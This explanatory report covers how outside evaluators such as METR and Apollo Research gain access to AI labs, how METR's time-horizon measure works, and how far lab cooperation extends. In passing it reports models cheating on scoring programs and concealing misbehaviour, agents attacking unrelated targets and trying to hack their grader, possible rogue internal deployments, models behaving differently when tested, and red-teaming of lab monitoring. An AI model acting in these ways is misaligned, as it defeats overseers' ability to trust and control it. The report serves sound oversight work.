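# Can third-party evaluators keep their influence over AI labs? Cooperation, access and published capability measures

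## Who evaluates AI labs from outside, and what do they measure?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI lab that tests the lab's models or examines its safety practices. AI labs here are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that develop the most advanced AI models. Labs also test their own models, and when they release a new one they usually describe the tests and results in a document called a system card. An evaluator adds the judgement of people the lab does not employ, but it often needs things that only the lab can provide, such as access to an unreleased model or time with the lab's staff. Labs mostly give this help by choice and can withdraw it.

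That dependence puts the evaluators' influence in doubt. Influence here means the power to change what a lab does, what the public knows or what governments require, and an evaluator can change one of these without changing the others.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. METR says it prototyped an approach in which a lab scales its planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models, and that many labs have since adopted policies built on that idea. It advises the European AI Office under a contract. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. The public knows METR mostly for one chart, which shows how long a task the best models can complete.

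Other nonprofits have other specialities. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. SecureBio measures how well models answer practical questions about working with viruses, since good answers could help someone build a biological weapon. Epoch AI tracks capabilities in general. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with the order reversed on software engineering alone. Such an index is a capability measure, a published figure for what a model can do, not how safely it behaves. Anyone who pays for a released model could run most such tests, so Epoch depends less on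 the labs' permission than evaluators that want to test models before release.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Both have tested models before release under agreements with labs. Among commercial firms, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and Gray Swan tries to break the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests.

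### Testing, reviewing and auditing

To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks and records what it does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of them in partnership with the developer, but it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. An evaluator can also test a lab's safeguards. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did similar work at OpenAI.

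In a review, the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions of a text the lab has written. The text is typically a risk report, in which the lab assesses the dangers its models pose. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer can learn about matters that no test of the model would reveal, such as how the lab uses it internally, but has to start from what the lab chose to write down.

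Auditors of a company's accounts work to a standard that the company did not write, have a right to see the books, and must report their findings to people other than the managers. No evaluator of AI labs had that position when METR began, and METR has had to correct people who thought it did. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement online by May 2024, asks readers not to regard METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and describes that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

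METR's reasons fairly describe what an audit would need. Its work fell under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release. Its access, meaning what a lab lets an evaluator use or see, was also too limited. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card for GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR was then part of, had tested several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks), and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that the Center would have to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgment" about the risky abilities of GPT-4 as released.

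Access has since improved a good deal, but the right to report has improved less. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model and its raw chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", so by its own description, its pre-release work was still testing rather than auditing more than three years after GPT-4.

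### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is known for its chart of AI models' time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wanted a single scale for both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a paragraph, and the models of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks don't allow this, because a test that the old model can partly pass is trivial for the new ones. They therefore measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

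The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. One of the quickest was to choose which of four files was most likely to contain a password, based on their names. Writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes, and making a financial testing program run thirty times faster took eight hours. A program scores every task, which keeps the results consistent but excludes work whose quality only a person could judge.

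Next, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks, and gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the models. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

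These human times are less certain than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating them as uncertain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the task times by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

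In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it connects each model to a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it) and starts six independent runs on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring program, and METR's standard method counts these as failures. This rule made little difference until GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR said neither figure was a robust measurement.

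The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the model's successes and failures. If p is the probability of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% time horizon, the curve is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The logarithms are to base 2, so the expression in the inner brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed expression is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the runs.

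Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and b = 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the bracket is −2 and p = 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. For a four-hour task p is 35%, and for a one-hour task it is 65%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.8. The bracket then equals ln 4 divided by 0.6, or 2.31, and a task 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours takes about 24 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and about 24 minutes at 80%. This ratio of five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

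The formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from five hours to ten. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held up fairly well. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and appear the same size on METR's chart.

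### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon of the best had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of working time between late 2028 and early 2031.

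That is now history. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved the tests to Inspect, a free software framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated 14 models and compared the doubling times, in days:

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

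The top row is a weak test of the revision, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of running them again. The other rows show faster growth on the new suite, partly because of the choice of tasks. The horizon estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR re-tested fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper although the models did not change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The acceleration does not depend on the revision, because doubling times get shorter in both columns as the starting point gets more recent.

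Figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In the same month, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

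METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Some press accounts gave the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven. Readers of those accounts would think the pace had barely changed, when it had nearly doubled.

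The update also covered work that calls for judgement, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

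### What a time horizon does not mean

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. The most common mistake is to read a two-hour horizon as meaning that the model can work alone for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

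A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to hand work to a model would need to know which kind of task they have, and they cannot learn that from the horizon. One of the 2025 paper's main authors pointed out in a later clarification for METR that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. The model in the worked example would reach 98% only on tasks of about 80 seconds, and even that figure relies on a part of the curve that METR has too few tasks to check.

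The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest, often openly, that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Investors have taken an interest in it too. But METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The human times also come from people new to the work. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

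*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the criticism further with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the time horizons projected for their models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed. The projections are based on Epoch's index and could account for part of the gap, but a factor of 30 is hard to explain that way alone. The gap also fits METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

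A time horizon does not measure whether a model would misuse its abilities. METR focused on capabilities in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation because it thought limited capability was the more important barrier to current models causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expected that to change as models improve. METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and took some comfort from how openly it did so. If a later model misbehaved less, evaluators would have to find out whether it had become safer or had learned to evade the lab's monitoring. METR wrote that they cannot determine this through ordinary pre-release testing without deep access to the lab's internal systems.

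## What can evaluators learn only if a lab cooperates?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the question it wants to answer. Anyone with a customer account can find out a good deal about what a released model can do. But to judge whether an unreleased model is safe to use inside the company that built it, an evaluator needs evidence that is mostly in the company's own records.

### What needs no permission

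Evaluators can pay to use a released model, as any customer can, and test it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Outsiders can then run the model on their own computers, read everything it writes and train away its refusals. The weights of DeepSeek and Qwen are public, so METR needed no help from their Chinese developers to test them.

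Some of the agent incidents collected in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) come from public system cards. Companies reported others to METR privately, and outsiders could not have found those in public documents.

Outsiders don't get a model until the lab releases it, and by then the lab's own staff may have been using it for a long time. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release therefore doesn't adequately manage the risk.

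Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons why evaluators need a lab's cooperation. A model used inside a lab might tamper with its successor's training or start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as how staff respond when a model does something worrying. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so good behaviour in tests just before release is weaker evidence than it seems.

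Apollo's main example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to Apollo, the problem arose during development, long before the final version of the model, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to work inside labs, but its point about timing holds, since testing a finished model can't stop what an unfinished version did months earlier.

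### What each kind of access adds

At minimum, a cooperating lab can share a model before release. The evaluator runs the same tests it would run after release, but the lab gets the results while it can still act on them. If the lab also shares models reserved for its own staff, the evaluator can measure the lab's best model, which may be well ahead of the best one it sells. The evaluator cannot tell from the model alone whether it has the right version, and the GPT-4 pilot never included the final version.

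Safeguards make a model's capabilities harder to measure. When a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have helped, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. In 2024, Google let outside groups test a February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks with its safety filters turned down or off. Testing this way lets evaluators estimate what someone could do with the model if the filters failed, but they need the filters on to test how likely that failure is. Labs also train models to refuse. To remove the effect of that training, an evaluator needs a version of the model without it or permission to fine-tune the model, whereas Google's testers had a chat window and a programming interface.

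With raw chains of thought, an evaluator can begin to investigate why a model did something. The reasoning behind a wrong answer might show an honest mistake or a plan to fool the scoring program. It might also include a remark that the task looks like a test. Labs often show customers only a summary, which can omit these details.

But the written reasoning is good evidence only if the model needs it to work things out and the lab has not trained the reasoning to look harmless. METR considered both conditions when it assessed four labs in early 2026. It concluded from information about the models' architecture that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without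 written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. An evaluator could run these tests and experiments with access to a model and its chain of thought, but METR had to ask the labs about the architecture and training.

With internal data and interviews, evaluators can study the company as well as the model, including how much work AI agents do there, what those agents may do without approval, and whether AI is speeding up the research. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence lets a reviewer check whether a lab's account of its own risks is consistent. The lab still selects the documents, and a reviewer cannot ask for one it has never heard of. Such a review can give a reasonably accurate picture as long as nobody at the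 lab lies outright.

Employee-like access makes evaluators less dependent on what the lab chooses to show them. An evaluator who works through company equipment and internal tools can follow up an odd result without sending a request and waiting for someone to choose what to send back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this makes assessments deeper and more flexible. Such access could also suit the labs, because they can apply stronger security controls than when an outsider tests a model through an external interface.

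Even an evaluator working inside a lab can learn only what the available evidence shows. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the non-public evidence could be read in several plausible ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it. If the lab's own staff do not know whether a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, access to the same evidence will not be enough for an evaluator to find out.

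### From informal pilots to four labs at once

METR did its early pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude 2, in the first half of 2023. It then seems to have had no special access for some time, although many people working on AI safety believed it had ongoing relationships with the labs and saw their models before release.

Other evaluators had little more access. In 2024, public information showed very few recent cases of a lab giving outsiders access before release. Google had given the UK institute minimal access to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had also shared the model with a small set of independent groups that could switch off the filters. Press reports and the UK government said that labs had promised the institute access before release, but the labs did not clarify what they had agreed to. At an AI summit that year, companies voluntarily committed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate",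 which left the decision to them. SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but no law helped it get access, so it had to arrange this with each lab.

METR explained that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. It said this was especially true of things that would take METR little labour, such as having a METR employee inside a lab to observe how the lab worked. So METR had the idea of an embedded evaluator roughly two years before any lab announced one. The public record of the time supports METR's account, though an evaluator has an obvious reason to blame the labs for its lack of access.

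Evaluators gained more access in 2025. METR tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 before their release, and Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. In October, METR published work that examined labs' methods and arguments. It reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, and it summarised its own recommendations on how OpenAI tested the dangers of gpt-oss, a model with public weights, along with what OpenAI did in response.

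The largest step before the autumn of 2026 was an exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February to March of that year. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each lab also shared a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each lab, then a public one after the labs had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

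With this material METR could examine whether the agents already at work inside these companies could get out of control, a question that tests of released models leave open. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR said the access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It designed the exercise around companies and intended to repeat it periodically, so that assessments would not have to wait for a release.

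In March 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's agent monitoring from inside the company, with access to internal systems. This access was similar to an employee's, but it was limited to one person and one question.

### Amodei's pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The essay called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was contributing more and more to building the next generation of AI, and that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable.

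Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. In the first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls them the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, which makes sense because rivals cannot see the work of a company that promises to slow down.

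Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, dates the news to 12 September. "Permanent" is stronger than the word in Amodei's plan, which is "ongoing", and because Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, it can also end it unilaterally. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, but METR is there at the company's invitation. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators one of five principles of AI legislation.

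Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on the same day as Amodei. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise is looser, and Anthropic's account of it includes no mention of employee-like access.

People who wanted to do or study this work quickly began specifying what such promises should mean. GovAI recommended in September that labs start immediately with three subjects: how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. It also called for continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access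 or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### What METR got at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, which gave SecureBio the kind of lab access it had been seeking in 2024.

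Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers would then have to trust METR rather than Anthropic on points they could not check.

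*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. Early coverage in Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) described free publication with limited exceptions for sensitive information, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic can therefore withhold the evidence for a conclusion that METR still publishes. In the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

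Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much difference the new terms made. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old arrangement and published it five days after the announcement. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, and its evaluators had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

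Anthropic made no redactions to the first review, even though it had the stronger right to do so. This may be because an evaluator with limited access has little sensitive information to reveal. As access deepens, more of what the evaluator learns will be information the lab wants to keep from competitors.

### The labs compared in late 2026

OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the other three pilots with the access METR has had at Anthropic, Google and Meta. A checkpoint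 is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

| Lab | Evaluator | Access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | Internal tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's risk team has | Ongoing since October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people) | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | First of two intended assessments |
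| OpenAI | Transluce | A few models with raw chains of thought, some internal evaluations, past transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Google and Meta | METR | Best internal models with raw chains of thought, selected internal information | One exercise, February to March 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in who decides where the evaluator looks. At OpenAI, each team has a defined subject and gets material for it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more as they work, and that OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It calls its position "not comparable" to employee-like access. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders have no other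 way to test.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and credits it for doing so voluntarily. He also thinks the pilots do not meet Altman's September pledge, and judging by Transluce's own description, he is right. A narrow assessment can still be strong. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. The checkpoints and records it will receive may be nearly all it needs to find out what went wrong there.

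Apollo is studying a much broader subject. It wants to know whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain publicly how the conditions limited the work. Apollo may publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

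By 4 December Apollo was using its right to discuss the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. The question about internal use is especially hard to answer from selected material, because an evaluator that finds no subversion in the records it receives cannot rule it out in the rest.

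Google and Meta gave METR the same broad kinds of access as the other two labs in the early 2026 exercise. This access went well beyond ordinary pre-release testing, but it was for a single assessment, and the labs supplied the internal information. xAI did not take part, although METR lists it among the companies with a published safety policy. METR has tested only released models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and evaluators can't use public weights to learn about a stronger model that a company may be using internally.

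The UK and US government institutes also test some models before release, but being part of a government does not by itself let them learn more than other evaluators. An institute faces the same limits Apollo described for the others if a lab gives it only a nearly finished model.

Outsiders can't use this to produce a full ranking of labs, because evaluators keep much of their access secret. METR gives non-public models animal codenames, and its staff often avoid naming the developer even among themselves. Its confidentiality policy also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a few such denials would let a listener work out what it does have. If METR says nothing about a lab, the lab may have refused access or granted it in confidence.

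## Why do labs cooperate, and what lets them stop?

METR's agreements with the labs are voluntary. A lab takes part if it expects to gain more than it loses, and it may change its mind as the findings come in.

### What a lab gains

A lab's assurance that its own models are safe does little to convince a government or a large customer, because the lab would probably say the same if it were wrong. An outside opinion is more convincing, provided the evaluator could have reached a different one. Labs therefore have some interest in evaluators they cannot fully control. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its October 2026 announcement, saying that more powerful models need harder risk assessments and that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

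Promises to governments add to the pressure. OpenAI presented its November pilots as a way of keeping its pledge under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

Some of the pressure comes from a lab's own staff. According to METR, an Anthropic employee started the March 2026 exercise in which a METR researcher attacked the company's agent monitoring. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. A lab that wants to keep such people has a reason to let evaluators in, though outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters to its management.

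Evaluators also give labs advice they can use. METR (2025) lists METR's recommendations on how OpenAI tested gpt-oss and how OpenAI responded to each. OpenAI published results for a version of the larger model that it had trained only to stop refusing, along with details of that training. At METR's request, it also explained that it used ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, because its other tests did not measure the ability to detect errors. But METR had also wanted clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, and OpenAI published none. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and METR raised the matter again. OpenAI thus accepted advice that improved its paper but not advice that would have constrained its later decisions. This is only one case, but a lab that is free to choose has a strong incentive to do the same.

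If a lab expects the law to require outside assessment one day, it can practise now, while mistakes have smaller consequences and it can still influence which practices become normal.

Finally, evaluators can support a lab's own policy positions. Anthropic wants AI companies to slow down together, and Amodei's plan relies on evaluators to check that they do. Anthropic could hardly ask its rivals to accept inspection while refusing it. Cotra describes much discussion of using evaluators to verify such "pacing commitments", so by September 2026 the idea had support well beyond one company. A lab that does not want a coordinated slowdown gains nothing from this and may even see it as a disadvantage.

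### What a lab pays

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text labs use to measure usage.

Cooperation does take up the labs' staff time. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its early 2026 exercise for the substantial effort they put into a process that had "no established template and many moving parts". Anthropic said its early work with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its own staff. One difficulty was keeping a model available to outsiders, with proper controls on who could use it, while engineers were rebuilding the systems that ran it.

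Delay is a drawback for labs when an assessment has to finish before a release, because they must either postpone the launch or cut the assessment short. METR avoided this problem in early 2026 by assessing companies over a fixed period, whether or not they had a release coming.

Labs that cooperate also risk leaks. An evaluator that works with several labs holds secrets each would like to keep from the others, and it has a much smaller security budget than they do. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but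 it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The May incident happened despite considerable precautions. In February, METR (2026) had described safeguards that included outside security experts, testing and audits at least once a year, and automatic escalation of alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours.

A lab can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the lab's own equipment, but publication can still reveal secrets. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible because METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and good evidence on that question would also show rivals what works.

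Of the ways cooperation can hurt a lab, damaging findings matter most for an evaluator's independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator or a competitor could quote either finding against Anthropic. Anthropic still gave METR far more access in October than in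 May, so the May review had evidently not made it unwilling to cooperate.

### When a lab stays

These gains and costs can go into a simple condition. A lab stays in an assessment while

B + R > C + pD

Here B is what the lab gains by taking part, R is what it loses if it is seen to refuse or leave, C is the remaining running cost, p is the chance of a damaging finding, and D is the harm that such a finding would do. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the condition is useful because it shows which of them a provision in an agreement changes. For example, a public pledge raises R, and a right to redact lowers D.

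Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 4, R is 3, C is 2 and D is 10. The lab stays as long as p is below (4 + 3 − 2)/10, or 50%. If it can leave without anyone noticing, R is zero and it leaves once p passes 20%. Of these quantities, p is the most likely to change during an assessment, because a lab may at first think bad news is unlikely and then raise its estimate after reading a draft.

Letting a lab leave in secret can make it more willing to join an evaluation. In this example, B, C and D are unchanged, p is 40%, and nobody would learn that the lab had refused an invitation. If joining commits the lab to publication, it can expect 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so it declines. If it can leave unseen once it knows the result, it still incurs the running cost of 2, but it stays and gains 4 in the 60% of cases where the result is good, and leaves and gains nothing in the rest. It can then expect 0.6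 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, so it joins. The public gets a report in six cases out of ten where it would have had none, but never learns about the other four, which it most needed to know about.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR was not in a strong position to bargain when it designed its 2026 exercise. In its November 2025 progress report, it announced a new line of work, regular and comprehensive risk assessments of the AI industry, and told donors that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). An assessment of the industry needs several large companies to take part, but no lab was required to.

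METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. A company could leave for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until it had approved some of its information for the public report. This silent exit was more valuable to a lab because METR wrote each company's private report before the company gave that approval. A company could therefore read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to leave without its participation being disclosed.

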